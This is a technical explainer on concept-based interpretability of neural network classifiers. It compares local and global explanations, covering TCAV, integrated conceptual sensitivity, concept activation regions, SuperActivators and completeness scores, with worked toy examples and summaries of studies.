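# Local and global explanations of the concepts a neural network has learned, and decompositions that give both

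## What a concept explanation says about one input and about a dataset

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns one number per class, such as "zebra", "horse" or "police van". Today's classifiers are neural networks with millions of learned parameters, and people can't tell from reading those parameters why a given photograph was classified as a zebra. Two families of methods try to explain the predictions of a trained network. Attribution methods give every pixel an importance score, usually shown as a heatmap over the picture. Concept-based methods describe the prediction through properties that people have words for, such as stripes, wheels or grass. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) illustrate the aim of concept-based methods by asking how much a "zebra" prediction depends on stripes.

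One reason to go beyond pixels when explaining a prediction is that a heatmap locates the evidence without identifying it. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows a heatmap for a photograph that a network labelled "Northern Flicker", a kind of woodpecker. The bright area covers the head, with its black eye and red stripe, but a viewer still cannot tell whether the colour or the shape of those parts mattered, or how much they counted compared with the feathers.

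Explanations also differ in scope. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) give a medical example in *Best of both worlds*. A local explanation describes why the model gave one patient a particular diagnosis, and a global explanation describes why it gives that diagnosis to a set of patients in general. Papers use "global" differently. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) reserves the word for explanations of the entire model and puts a "semi-local" level below it, while *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) allows a global technique to cover a subgroup of the data. Kim and colleagues, like Schrouff and colleagues, count a statement about one whole class as global.

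### A classifier cut in two

To look inside a classifier f, concept methods first split it at some layer, so that f = g∘h. The function h turns a picture into a vector of numbers, called the activation, and g, the prediction head, turns the activation into class scores. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) uses this split to describe a range of concept methods in one notation. In a convolutional network, the activation is instead a grid of vectors, one for each region of the picture. For example, *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) describes a layer of the network VGG-16 with a 7 × 7 grid of vectors, each 512 numbers long. Many networks average the last such grid into a single vector and then apply a linear head.

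A toy classifier with three numbers in place of 512 is enough to show the rest. Suppose a photograph of a zebra on grass produces the activation a = (5, 5, 3). The head holds a weight vector for the zebra class, w = (0.4, 2.2, 0), and a constant called the bias, b = −4. The class score, or logit, is the inner product of weights and activation plus the bias. An inner product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results:

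0.4 × 5 + 2.2 × 5 + 0 × 3 − 4 = 9.

Let the classifier answer "zebra" whenever this score is above zero.

None of the three numbers is labelled "stripes", and in a real network usually no single unit corresponds closely to a word either. Researchers commonly treat a concept as a direction, a vector of length one in the space of activations. The inner product of an activation with that direction measures how far the activation extends along it. If stripes correspond to the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), the photograph has a stripes value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. If "brown" is (0.8, −0.6, 0) and "grass" is (0, 0, 1), the same photograph scores 1 on brown and 3 on grass. Identifying a concept with one unit of the network is the special case in which the direction runs along an axis, as grass does here.

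A concept may need more than one direction. Stripes and brown together span a plane, and someone might reasonably treat that plane, a two-dimensional subspace, as a single concept, "coat". The concept's value for the photograph is then the vector (5, 5, 0), the photograph's component in that subspace. This vector describes what sort of coat the picture shows, and its length (about 7.1) can measure how strongly the concept appears. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff, 2023) defines concepts in this more general way.

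### Presence and contribution

The weight vector's inner products with the stripes, brown and grass directions are 2, −1 and 0. Because the head is linear, a concept's contribution to the score is its value multiplied by the weight along its direction. The table adds a second photograph, of a zebra in a bare, dusty enclosure, which the classifier scores 3.

| Concept | Value, photo 1 | Value, photo 2 | Zebra weight | Contribution, photo 1 | Contribution, photo 2 | Mean contribution |
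|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 7 | 5 | 2 | +14 | +10 | +12 |
| Brown | 1 | 3 | −1 | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| Grass | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Grass is present in the first photograph, with a value of 3, but it did not change the zebra score because the zebra weights have no component in the grass direction. Across the class, grass appears in half of the zebra pictures but likewise plays no part in recognising zebras. Brown is present in both pictures and lowers the zebra score each time. A display that only shows where concepts appear would present all three concepts in the same way.

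People easily confuse whether a network encodes a concept with whether it uses that concept, partly because the first is much simpler to measure. Schrouff and colleagues trained a small network to report the orientation of bars in noisy images. The bars were red or green and horizontal or vertical, with colour independent of orientation. The network got every test image right. A linear classifier fitted to its activations could read off colour as well as orientation, so the network had encoded colour even though it did not need it for the task.

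The gap between a concept's presence and its contribution also appears outside toy images. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes it in neuroscience, where researchers can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it. The paper also cites language models that encode linguistic properties their training task never required. Achtibat and colleagues note that the picture that most excites a single unit in an image network is not always one for which the unit mattered. Presence and contribution do tend to go together. Vielhaben and colleagues compared maps of where a concept is active with maps of where it raises the class score, over ten ImageNet classes, and found a mean correlation of 0.45, which is far too weak for one map to replace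 the other.

Saying that a concept changed the prediction also requires care. With a linear head, the concept's contribution can be calculated directly. When further nonlinear layers follow, an investigator has to intervene on the concept and measure the effect, which depends on the size of the intervention. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, examined a feature in the language model Gemma 2 that responds to names of people, films or places that the model lacks information about. Earlier work had added this feature at about twice the length of the model's own activation vector, and the model then declined to answer almost every question about unknown entities. Che and Li instead set the feature to values that it takes on ordinary questions, and the rate of declining barely changed. They therefore separate four claims: that a feature tracks a concept, that pushing it changes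 behaviour, that its natural values are enough to produce the behaviour, and that the model's own computation depends on it, which is the only one that amounts to use. Removing a feature is not enough to establish whether the model uses it because, as Hu and colleagues note, later parts of a network can partly compensate for the loss.

An explanation of one input can also miss the effect of a concept that is absent. *What is Missing?* (2026) describes units that fire when a concept is missing, because the concept inhibits the unit while another concept or the unit's bias supplies a steady positive input. Suppose the "horse" score in the toy classifier has a bias of +6 and a weight of −2 on stripes. An unstriped animal scores 6, all of it attributed to the bias. Stripes contribute zero, even though their absence is what distinguishes this picture from a zebra's.

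A contribution is therefore always relative to some baseline, which in the toy classifier is an activation of all zeros. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, argue that people also assign blame this way, by comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the cause. For images, they suggest a black image as a neutral baseline. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that a baseline is necessary. If a function returns 5 for every input, no input feature makes a difference, so every feature should get a score of zero. But without a baseline, the scores would have to add up to 5.

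### Why heatmaps do not average and concept values do

Averaging the heatmaps for a thousand zebra photographs pixel by pixel doesn't show what a network relies on to recognize zebras, because the same pixel position shows different things in different photographs. The pixel in row 40, column 60 may fall on a striped flank in one photograph, on sky in the next and on another zebra's ear in a third. The average would be a bright blur near the middle of the frame, mostly reflecting where photographers place animals.

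The remaining option is to look at the heatmaps one by one and generalise by eye. Kim and colleagues doubt that this works, and ask what a viewer should conclude about cats in general from two heatmaps, one of which has brighter ears. Vielhaben and colleagues add that a viewer who groups heatmaps into common themes is likely to find the themes they expected. Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, had this difficulty when matching parts of birds across pictures. Two heatmaps may both highlight a white wing patch without their bright pixels overlapping, because the birds face different ways. They therefore compared each heatmap with the maps of the network's individual neurons, and grouped heatmaps with similar profiles of similarity to those neurons. This lets them match wing patches wherever they appear in the picture.

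Concept values already have this common coordinate. The 7 and the 5 in the stripes row of the table are both measured along the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), so their average is meaningful, as an average height is. Contributions can be averaged in the same way if the baseline also stays fixed. Sharing a direction does not guarantee that people would call both pictures "striped".

Averaging concept contributions over a class can hide the fact that the class has several typical forms. Fel and colleagues grouped ImageNet pictures of espresso by which concepts mattered for each picture. The network recognized the largest group mainly by the coffee in the cup, and other groups mainly by the latte art, the foam, or the handle of the cup. For zucchini, the groups included sliced zucchini and the flower of the plant. A single list of average contributions for "espresso" would describe a mixture that few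 of the photographs resemble. Positive and negative contributions can also cancel out. A concept that adds 4 to the score of half the pictures and subtracts 4 from the other half has an average contribution of zero, the same as a concept that never affects the score.

### Three statements that all go by the name "global"

Papers on concept explanations make at least three kinds of claim about a whole class or model, and these require different evidence.

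The most direct way to describe a dataset is to average local contributions, which is how Schrouff and colleagues get from single pictures to a class. In the table, stripes add 12 to the zebra score on average. Computing this average requires pictures, but no labels beyond the choice of class, and the result depends on which pictures are used. Adding more photographs from dusty enclosures will make brown count more heavily against "zebra", even though the network has not changed. Many methods then reduce the numbers to a ranking. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for concept explanations of language models, tests whether explanations rank concepts in the order of their true causal effects. Its reference ranking uses the sum of the absolute values of a concept's effects on the different output classes, so that a rise in one class does not cancel a fall in another.

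A second kind of statement concerns the classifier's weights. The zebra weight vector has a component of 2 along stripes, −1 along brown and 0 along grass. Computing these components requires no photographs once the directions are known, though finding the directions generally does. Vielhaben and colleagues use the weights for their global relevance scores, which has the major advantage that the result does not change with the test set. However, the weights do not reflect how often a concept occurs. If the zebra weights had a component of 10 along some direction that no real picture ever activates, a ranking by weight would place it above stripes, even though its average contribution would be zero. The approach also requires a linear head, because otherwise there is no single weight vector for each class.

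The third kind of claim is about how well one could predict the network's predictions from the values of a set of concepts alone. Yeh and colleagues measure this as classification accuracy on labelled pictures, relative to the accuracy of the original network. This measure applies to the whole set and doesn't show which concepts in it contribute to the accuracy. This kind of claim also needs the most data, because someone must first fit a mapping from concept values back to activations and then test it.

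### Three senses of completeness

Papers on all of these approaches call explanations "complete", but they use the word in different senses. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) gives the first two senses below separate names and distinguishes both from the third.

- Attribution completeness: the contributions, together with a stated baseline, add up to the model's output for that input. This is the sense of Sundararajan and colleagues, who stated it for pixels and other input features.
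- Model completeness: the concept values of an input retain enough information to recover the model's predictions. Kůr and colleagues measure the recovery of the model's own outputs, whereas the accuracy score of Yeh and colleagues checks the recovered predictions against the true labels.
- Weight completeness: the fraction of a class weight vector's squared length that lies in the span of the concepts. Vielhaben and colleagues call this simply a completeness score, and use "completeness relation" for sums of the first sort.

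The toy classifier shows how much the three kinds of completeness can differ. If stripes and grass are the only concepts and brown is left out, the baseline of −4 and the contributions of 14 and 0 add up to 10 for the first photograph. The true score is 9, so attribution completeness fails. Adding the residual, the part of the activation that neither concept covers, restores it with a contribution of −1. Without the residual, the sums for the two photographs are 10 and 6, while the true scores are 9 and 3. All four are above zero, so the explanation still recovers the label "zebra" for both photographs. The weight vector has a squared length of 5, of which stripes account for 4 and grass for 0, so weight completeness is 0.8. In their main experiments, Vielhaben and colleagues add concepts until weight completeness reaches 0.5. The concepts then account for half of the squared length of the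 weights, but a reader used to the accuracy-based score could easily mistake this for half of the network's predictive power.

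## Concepts chosen by the user: from class-level tests to single predictions

The toy classifier had known directions for stripes, brown and grass. In a real network, a simple way to find such directions is to run pictures of the concept through the network and look at the activations they produce. Kim and colleagues built Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) on this approach. The user chooses the concept, which doesn't have to be one of the network's classes or a label in its training data. TCAV gives results only for whole classes, but other researchers have since adapted it to single predictions.

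### How TCAV tests a concept

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" score. TCAV then takes five steps:

1. The analyst collects pictures of striped things and a second set of random pictures. For some concepts, Kim and colleagues needed only 30 pictures from an image search engine.
2. The analyst runs both sets through the network up to a chosen layer and records the activations.
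3. A linear classifier learns to tell the two groups of activations apart, which it does with a flat boundary. The concept activation vector, v, has length one, is perpendicular to this boundary and points to the striped side.
4. For each zebra picture, the analyst calculates how fast the zebra score would change if the activation a moved slightly in the direction v. This rate is the directional derivative, ∇g(a)·v. Here g is the zebra score as a function of the activation, and the gradient ∇g(a) lists its slopes along each entry of a.
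5. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which this derivative is positive.

A TCAV score of 0.9 for stripes means that a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score for 90% of the zebra pictures.

Any two sets of pictures produce a vector, even if both are random, so a high score could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a different batch of random pictures each time, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. Schrouff and colleagues noticed that the published code instead compares the scores with those of vectors fitted to random pictures alone, and they use the code as their reference.

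Related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have vectors that point in similar directions. Kim and colleagues recommend using a relative vector for such concepts. The analyst trains the linear classifier to separate pictures of one concept from pictures of the other, and the resulting vector measures which of the two an activation resembles more.

To test TCAV where the right answer was approximately known, Kim and colleagues made a dataset of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written on each picture. They trained four networks on versions with different rates of wrong captions. A network could learn to use the caption, the object or both, and its accuracy on pictures without captions showed roughly how much it depended on the object. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the object, and TCAV gave the object a high score. For cucumbers, both reliance on the object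 and its TCAV score rose as the captions became less reliable. Fifty people looked at heatmaps for two of these networks and judged whether the object or the caption mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. Aneurysms had a fairly high TCAV score for level 1, although doctors associate them with a higher level. The network often mistook level 1 for level 2, so the score helped identify a plausible source of the error.

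### A significant score for a concept the network ignores

TCAV uses the signs of the derivatives and ignores their sizes. In the toy classifier, the zebra score has a slope of 2 along stripes for every picture, so stripes have a TCAV score of 1. A slope of 0.001 for every picture would give the same score. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a golf ball, for which "grass" and "dimples" could have identical TCAV scores even if one contributes far more to the prediction.

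Schrouff and colleagues found that this can make TCAV misleading. They tested TCAV on their network that reports the orientation of red or green bars. Changing a bar's colour moved the network's predicted probability by only about 0.001 on average, so the network hardly used colour. Colour was still significant in two of the three layers, because its derivatives, though smaller than those for orientation, had signs consistent enough to pass the test.

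An irrelevant concept should have a TCAV score of about 0.5. But when Schrouff and colleagues refitted the concept vectors on resampled pictures, the scores of irrelevant concepts jumped between 0 and 1. A score based on the signs of slopes will tend to do this near the end of a network. If the remaining layer is linear, a class score has the same slope along v for every picture, so all the signs agree, however small the slope is. A slight change in the fitted vector can then flip them all at once.

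### From slopes to integrated conceptual sensitivity

The size of the directional derivative can be a poor explanation of the prediction for a single picture. The derivative measures how the output would change if the picture had slightly more of the concept, which can differ greatly from how much the concept has already contributed. Suppose the probability of "zebra" climbs steadily from 0 to 1 as the stripes value goes from 0 to 4, and then stays at 1. For a picture with a stripes value of 7, the derivative is zero, even though the prediction is due entirely to stripes.

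Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced for pixels and other input features, solves this by averaging the slope over the whole way from a baseline to the input. For a function F, an input x and a baseline x′, the attribution of feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

As t goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + t(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, and the integral is the average slope along feature i on that line. In the example, the slope is 1/4 for the first four of the seven units and zero for the rest, which averages to 1/7. The attribution to stripes is therefore 7 × 1/7 = 1, the entire change in probability. With several features, the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′) by the chain rule, so integrated gradients has attribution completeness.

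Schrouff and colleagues move this calculation to the activations and replace the feature with a concept vector. They call the result integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS). For a class k, it is

ICS = (a − a′)·v × ∫₀¹ ∇gₖ(a′ + t(a − a′))·v dt,

where a is the picture's activation, a′ is the baseline's activation and gₖ is the predicted probability of class k. The first factor measures how much more of the concept the picture has than the baseline does. The second is TCAV's directional derivative, averaged along the line. To get a global explanation, Schrouff and colleagues average the ICS scores over many pictures, which keeps the sizes that TCAV discards.

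ICS lacks the completeness of integrated gradients, whose attributions add up to the whole change in probability only over a full set of coordinates. If we rotate the activation space so that v is the first axis of an orthonormal basis (perpendicular vectors of length one that span the space), ICS is the attribution of that axis, and the rest of the change is attributed to axes with no named concept. The concepts a user picks rarely form such a basis. Some overlap, as "striped" and "horse" may, and a handful of vectors spans only a small part of a space with hundreds of dimensions. A single score can exceed the whole change in probability if other directions offset it, although Schrouff and colleagues rarely saw scores above 1.

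### Baselines and two exact formulas

Every ICS score depends on the baseline, and Schrouff and colleagues tried many. Some are meant to carry no information, such as a black image, a white image, random noise or the average image. But images that are neutral for a network are hard to find. The bar network gave a black image a 62% probability of being a vertical bar, and a white image 100%. An entropy-maximizing baseline avoids this problem by construction, because it is a nearby activation for which the network gives the classes roughly equal probabilities.

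Other baselines remove the concept from the picture's own activation. The concept-forgetting baseline is a′ = a − λv, where λ > 0 sets how much to remove. The concept-occluding baseline removes just enough to put the activation on the boundary of the linear classifier that produced v.

For two combinations of baseline and network, Schrouff and colleagues solve the integral exactly. The first applies to the last layer of a classifier with two classes. Let z = w·a + b be the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) the probability. The baseline is the nearest activation with a probability of 0.5, which is a′ = a − zw/‖w‖². The formula then follows in three steps:

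- The picture differs from the baseline by zw/‖w‖², so the first factor of ICS is z(v·w)/‖w‖².
- The score rises evenly from 0 to z along the line, so the directional derivative averages (v·w)(σ(z) − 0.5)/z.
- In the product of the two, z cancels out, which leaves ICS = (v·w/‖w‖)² × (σ(z) − 0.5).

v·w/‖w‖ is the cosine of the angle between the concept vector and the class weights. The squared cosines for an orthonormal basis add up to one, by Pythagoras' theorem, so the ICS scores of all the basis vectors add up to σ(z) − 0.5, the change in probability from the baseline. Orthonormal concepts that span only part of the space account for a fraction of this change equal to their weight completeness.

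In the toy classifier, stripes, brown and grass do form an orthonormal basis, so the sums work out:

| Concept | Squared cosine | ICS, photo 1 | ICS, photo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 0.8 | 0.400 | 0.362 |
| Brown | 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.091 |
| Grass | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 0.500 | 0.453 |

If concepts overlap, their scores no longer add up to the change they are supposed to explain. Suppose the user replaces brown with a concept in the direction (0, 1, 0), perhaps "high contrast". Its squared cosine is 0.97. Adding the 0.8 for stripes gives 1.77, which is 77% more than the change.

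This baseline has a serious limitation for local explanations, because the picture enters the formula only through the overall score z. Stripes get four times as much as brown in both photographs, and would in any other, whether it shows many stripes or few. The scores add up, but they can't show that one zebra prediction relied on stripes more than another did. Brown also gets a positive score, although the zebra weight along brown is negative. The baseline for the first photograph has a brown value of 2.8 and the photograph itself has a value of 1, so being less brown than the baseline raises the photograph's zebra score.

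The second exact formula is for classifiers with any number of classes and uses the concept-forgetting baseline. The picture and the baseline then differ only along v. Every other direction gets an attribution of zero, so by completeness v gets the whole change:

ICS = gₖ(a) − gₖ(a′).

This score is easy to interpret as the drop in class probability from removing the concept. However, each concept now has its own baseline. If either of two concepts is enough for a confident prediction, removing just one changes little, so both score near zero. The results also depend on λ. A small λ makes all scores small, and a large one makes nearly every direction seem to matter.

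Removing a concept from an activation also may not remove it from the picture. Schrouff and colleagues reversed a concept in an activation, then found an input that produced the reversed activation but looked identical to the original picture. The network made the same prediction for both.

Visual-TCAV, by De Santis and colleagues, combines concept vectors with integrated gradients in a different way and also locates the concept in the picture. It first computes integrated gradients for every channel and position of a layer, from an all-zero baseline, and keeps only the positive values. It then weights each channel by how closely it matches the concept and each position by how strongly the concept appears there. The sum is the concept's attribution for that picture, and averaging it over about 200 pictures gives a class-level score. The same channel can count towards several concepts, such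 as "car" and "wheel", and De Santis and colleagues say that users should not add up the attributions of different concepts.

### Tests on bars, pasted objects and photographs

ICS avoids TCAV's mistake on the bar images. In the network that reports orientation, colour scores close to zero. Orientation scores about 50% for vertical bars and −50% for horizontal ones, so the scores also describe single pictures correctly.

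The second test uses BAM, a dataset of objects pasted onto unrelated scenes. Schrouff and colleagues trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. For each concept, they took its score in the network where it is relevant and subtracted its highest score in the network where it is irrelevant. The ideal difference for TCAV is 0.5, because a relevant concept should score 1 and an irrelevant one 0.5. In the last layer of a ResNet50, a common image network, the median difference was 1 for two of the six concepts and at most 0.06 for the other four. For ICS, a larger difference is better, and it was between 0.73 and 0.92.

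These ICS results used the concept-forgetting baseline with λ set to 100. For the same layer, a black image as the baseline gave differences of 0.15 to 0.21, and the entropy-maximizing baseline gave only 0.03 to 0.06. The order is right with all three baselines, but the sizes can be interpreted only relative to the baseline. ICS also did badly in earlier layers. Schrouff and colleagues suspect that these layers have too many dimensions for the number of example pictures, so the fitted vectors vary from run to run. On the bar images, cutting the number of pictures per dimension from 30 to 0.1 reduced the difference from 45% to 15%. ICS can be sensitive to errors in the fitted vector because the exact formula squares the cosine. A vector whose cosine with the right direction is 0.1 would receive just 1% of the change.

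Nobody knows the true answer for ImageNet photographs, so the results on them are only suggestive. For "zebra", TCAV and ICS both gave high scores to "striped" and "horse", but they disagreed about "dotted" and "zigzagged". TCAV gave these two very low scores, which would mean that they count against "zebra", while their ICS scores were no different from those of random vectors. In three pictures, "striped" scored higher and "horse" lower the closer the zebra was to the camera. This is what a person would expect, but the authors picked the pictures by hand.

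For "basketball", TCAV gave the ball, hoop, floor and jersey a score of 1, and it also gave high scores to the players' perceived gender (0.85) and race (0.91). ICS ranked the ball first and the hoop second, and its scores for gender and race were indistinguishable from chance. Schrouff and colleagues warn that this does not prove the network is unbiased. Their bar experiments support the warning by showing that poorly fitted vectors also push ICS towards zero. The linear classifier for race was right only 75% of the time, compared with about 99% for the objects.

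### Whether the explanations helped people

Schrouff and colleagues also tested whether ICS helps people predict what a network will do. Seventy-eight machine learning researchers and practitioners completed the study. Each saw 40 pictures chosen to include difficult cases, such as a cross between a zebra and a donkey. For each picture, participants said whether they would label it a zebra and whether they expected the network to. One group received only basic facts about the network and a few example predictions. A second group also saw global explanations, which showed how six concepts (animal, striped, savannah, four-legged, horse shape and colour) usually affected the zebra prediction. A third group saw all of this and the ICS scores for each picture.

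| Group | Participants | Accuracy | Agreement between participants (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 27 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Global explanations | 28 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Global and local explanations | 23 | 0.82 | 0.60 |

Global explanations did not help participants and may have hurt slightly. The task was about individual pictures, many of them unusual, and an average over ordinary zebras gives little information about such pictures. Adding the local scores clearly improved participants' accuracy and made their guesses more alike.

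The study can't show whether the two kinds of explanation together work better than local explanations alone, because no group saw only local explanations. Some participants did report giving more weight to a local score if the concept was important globally.

The local scores may also have revealed the network's answer. ICS splits up the change in the network's probability of "zebra" between a baseline and the picture. If the two probabilities are close, the scores will often all be near zero, as they were for the zebra-donkey cross, which the network did not classify as a zebra. A participant could learn to answer "no" whenever the scores were near zero, without thinking about stripes. The instructions encouraged something close to this, because participants were told that positive scores meant a higher likelihood of "zebra". In a fairer test, participants would predict the effect of a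 change to the picture, such as painting over the stripes.

Participants were unsure about flat scores, and asked whether the six concepts covered everything the network used and whether scores of zero meant a prediction of "no". This doubt matters most on the 11 pictures that most participants thought the network got wrong, and there the benefit of local scores was smallest. Accuracy was 0.74 with them and 0.68 without, which was not a significant difference. ICS cannot resolve the doubt, because the user may always have left out the concept that mattered. ACE, which finds concepts for TCAV automatically, relies less on the user's imagination, and a completeness score for the whole set of concepts can show that something is missing.

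### Whether one vector can serve both levels

TCAV and ICS use the same concept vector for every picture. This makes their scores comparable across pictures, but it assumes that the concept lies in one direction wherever it appears. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) shows why this assumption can fail even in a network that classifies perfectly. Suppose the activations of tigers, lions, zebras and cows lie at the four corners of a square, with tigers opposite zebras. A straight line can cut off any one corner, so a linear head can recognize each animal. But no straight line separates the two striped animals from the two plain ones, so there is no single vector for "striped", even though the activations of the two groups don't overlap.

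Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore represent a concept by a region. They fit a classifier with a curved boundary to the example activations, so the region can consist of several separate clusters. Their global score, TCAR, is the share of a class's pictures whose activations fall inside the region. They compared it with the share of pictures in which human annotators had marked the concept as present:

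| Dataset | Correlation with annotations, TCAR | Correlation with annotations, TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeat recordings | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Bird photographs | 0.86 | 0.52 |

TCAV associated American crows with yellow wings, for example, and TCAR did not. The results show that curved regions detect concepts better, but not that TCAR explains predictions better, because TCAR never uses the prediction head. It measures how often a concept is present in a class, so it is bound to do well against annotations of presence. TCAV is meant to measure whether the concept affects the score, which the annotations don't record.

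The method's local explanations have the same limit. Crabbé and van der Schaar define a concept density, which is high where an activation resembles the positive examples more than the negative ones. They apply a pixel attribution method, such as integrated gradients, to this density. The resulting heatmap shows which pixels make the picture count as striped, but it doesn't measure their effect on the zebra score.

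Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, start by fitting a separate vector to each picture, using pictures in which someone has outlined the concept. For each picture, they find the weights that make a weighted sum of the layer's channels match the outline as closely as possible, and call these weights the picture's local concept embedding. They then cluster the embeddings of all the pictures. The average of a cluster is a vector for one variety of the concept, and the average of all the embeddings is a global vector.

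Mikriukov and colleagues found that in networks that detect objects, the vectors for "car" formed three groups, for nearby, mid-distance and distant cars. In networks that only classify pictures, they found just the first two groups, possibly because these networks are trained mostly on pictures of objects close up. The vectors for cars, trucks and buses also overlapped, partly because "truck" covered everything from vans to semi-trailers and partly because annotators had sometimes labelled the same vehicle as both a car and a truck.

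Mikriukov and colleagues measured how much precision is lost at each step from local vectors to a global one by using the vectors to outline the concept in pictures. The local vectors did best, but each was tested on the picture it came from, so their result is an upper limit. The cluster averages did about as well as, or slightly better than, Net2Vec, an established method that fits one vector to all pictures at once. A single average of all the local vectors did worse than Net2Vec. Averaging all the local vectors mixes the concept's varieties together, whereas a few vectors per concept can keep them separate without losing accuracy compared with Net2Vec.

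When each picture has its own vector, however, contributions can't be averaged across pictures, because they are measured along different directions. Grouping the vectors restores a common direction within each group, so one could average contributions separately for nearby cars and for distant cars. The local vectors also depend on the background, because each separates the concept only from what else is in that picture. A cat on a sofa and a cat next to a dog can have different vectors even if the network represents both cats in the same way.

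In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) keep the global vector but rely only on the strongest responses to it. They study transformers, which split a picture or text into small pieces called tokens and compute an activation for each one. The tokens that belong to a concept often respond to its vector no more strongly than unrelated tokens do. Even in the best layers, only about 40% of the concept's tokens scored above the 98th percentile of unrelated tokens. But most pictures that contain the concept have at least one token above this threshold, which they call a SuperActivator.

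They count a concept as present if the picture's strongest token exceeds a threshold. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, this gave an F1 score (a measure that combines missed detections and false alarms) of 0.83, compared with 0.69 for the best alternative, asking the model directly. Detection usually worked best when the threshold admitted only the top 5–10% of the concept's own tokens, because lower thresholds admitted too many unrelated ones.

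Goldberg and colleagues then use these tokens to locate the concept. The usual approach is to use an attribution method to find which parts of the picture make its activations similar to the global concept vector. They replace that vector with a local target, the average activation of the picture's own SuperActivators. For a person in a kitchen, the map based on the global vector also highlighted jars and pans, while the map based on the local target mostly highlighted the person. In their main comparison, on COCO and a collection of student essays, the local target matched or beat the global vector in overlap with human annotations for all nine attribution methods they tried.

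The local maps also did better on faithfulness tests, which add or remove the highlighted tokens and measure how the similarity to the target changes. This result is harder to interpret because the two maps have different targets, and a target made from a picture's own tokens is likely to resemble that picture more. The comparison also leaves out pictures without SuperActivators, since they have no local target.

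The local target still requires the global vector, which picks out the SuperActivators. The global vector provides a common scale on which a threshold is meaningful for every picture, and the local average then describes the form the concept takes in one picture. Both kinds of map show where the model represents a concept. Measuring how much the concept contributed to a prediction would still require a calculation like ICS, and Goldberg and colleagues did not test whether a local target would improve that calculation.

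## Measuring whether a set of concepts is sufficient: completeness scores and ConceptSHAP

TCAV and ICS score one concept at a time, so they can't show whether a set of concepts leaves something out. The completeness score of Yeh and colleagues tests this by measuring how well the network classifies pictures using only the concepts in the set. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) suggests that users can look for further concepts that might matter if the score is low.

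### From concept scores back to a prediction

The calculation starts from m concept vectors, which can come from any source, and takes four steps:

1. For each region of a picture, take the inner product of the region's activation, scaled to length one, with each concept vector.
2. Replace every value below a threshold β with zero. Yeh and colleagues reason that a small inner product means only that the region does not resemble the concept.
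3. Scale the m values for each region to a vector of length one, and join the vectors of all regions. The result, s(x), is the concept score of picture x. With ten concepts and the 7 × 7 grid of VGG-16, it has 490 numbers, compared with 25,088 in the activation.
4. Turn s(x) back into an activation with a learned map r, and let the unchanged prediction head g classify it. For r, Yeh and colleagues use a small neural network with 500 hidden units, trained to make g give the correct label.

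The completeness score of a set of concepts S is

η(S) = (accuracy from concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the model − chance).

The "accuracy from concepts" is the accuracy of g(r(s(x))) on held-out pictures, using the best r found in training. Suppose a network distinguishes 50 animals with an accuracy of 0.9, and the concepts alone give 0.8. Chance accuracy is 0.02, so completeness is (0.8 − 0.02)/(0.9 − 0.02) = 0.78/0.88, or about 0.89.

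Yeh and colleagues keep g instead of training a new classifier directly on the concept scores, because they want the result to depend on the network they are explaining and because training r alone takes less computation.

### Two concepts that are useless apart

A set of concepts can be sufficient even if none of its members is informative alone. Suppose a network answers "yes" when exactly one of two concepts, A and B, is present (a rule called exclusive or, or XOR), and each concept appears in half of the pictures, independently of the other. Someone who knows only whether A is present has a 50% chance of predicting the answer, because B is equally likely to be present or absent. The same is true of someone who knows only about B. Each concept alone therefore has a completeness of 0, while the two together have a completeness of 1.

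Yeh and colleagues give this example for any number of concepts. If the answer depends on the XOR of ten concepts, any nine of them score 0. A low score therefore doesn't mean the concepts in the set are irrelevant, because one missing concept can make the others useless.

TCAV can miss both concepts in the XOR example because it relies on slopes. Let a be 1 if concept A is present and 0 otherwise, and define b the same way for concept B. The output is a + b − 2ab, and its slope along a is 1 − 2b, which is +1 when B is absent and −1 when B is present. Half of the "yes" pictures contain only A and half contain only B, so the slope is positive for exactly half of them. This gives A a TCAV score of 0.5, the same as for an irrelevant concept, and the same holds for B. The slopes for single pictures are large, but the class-level score doesn't show this because their signs are evenly split.

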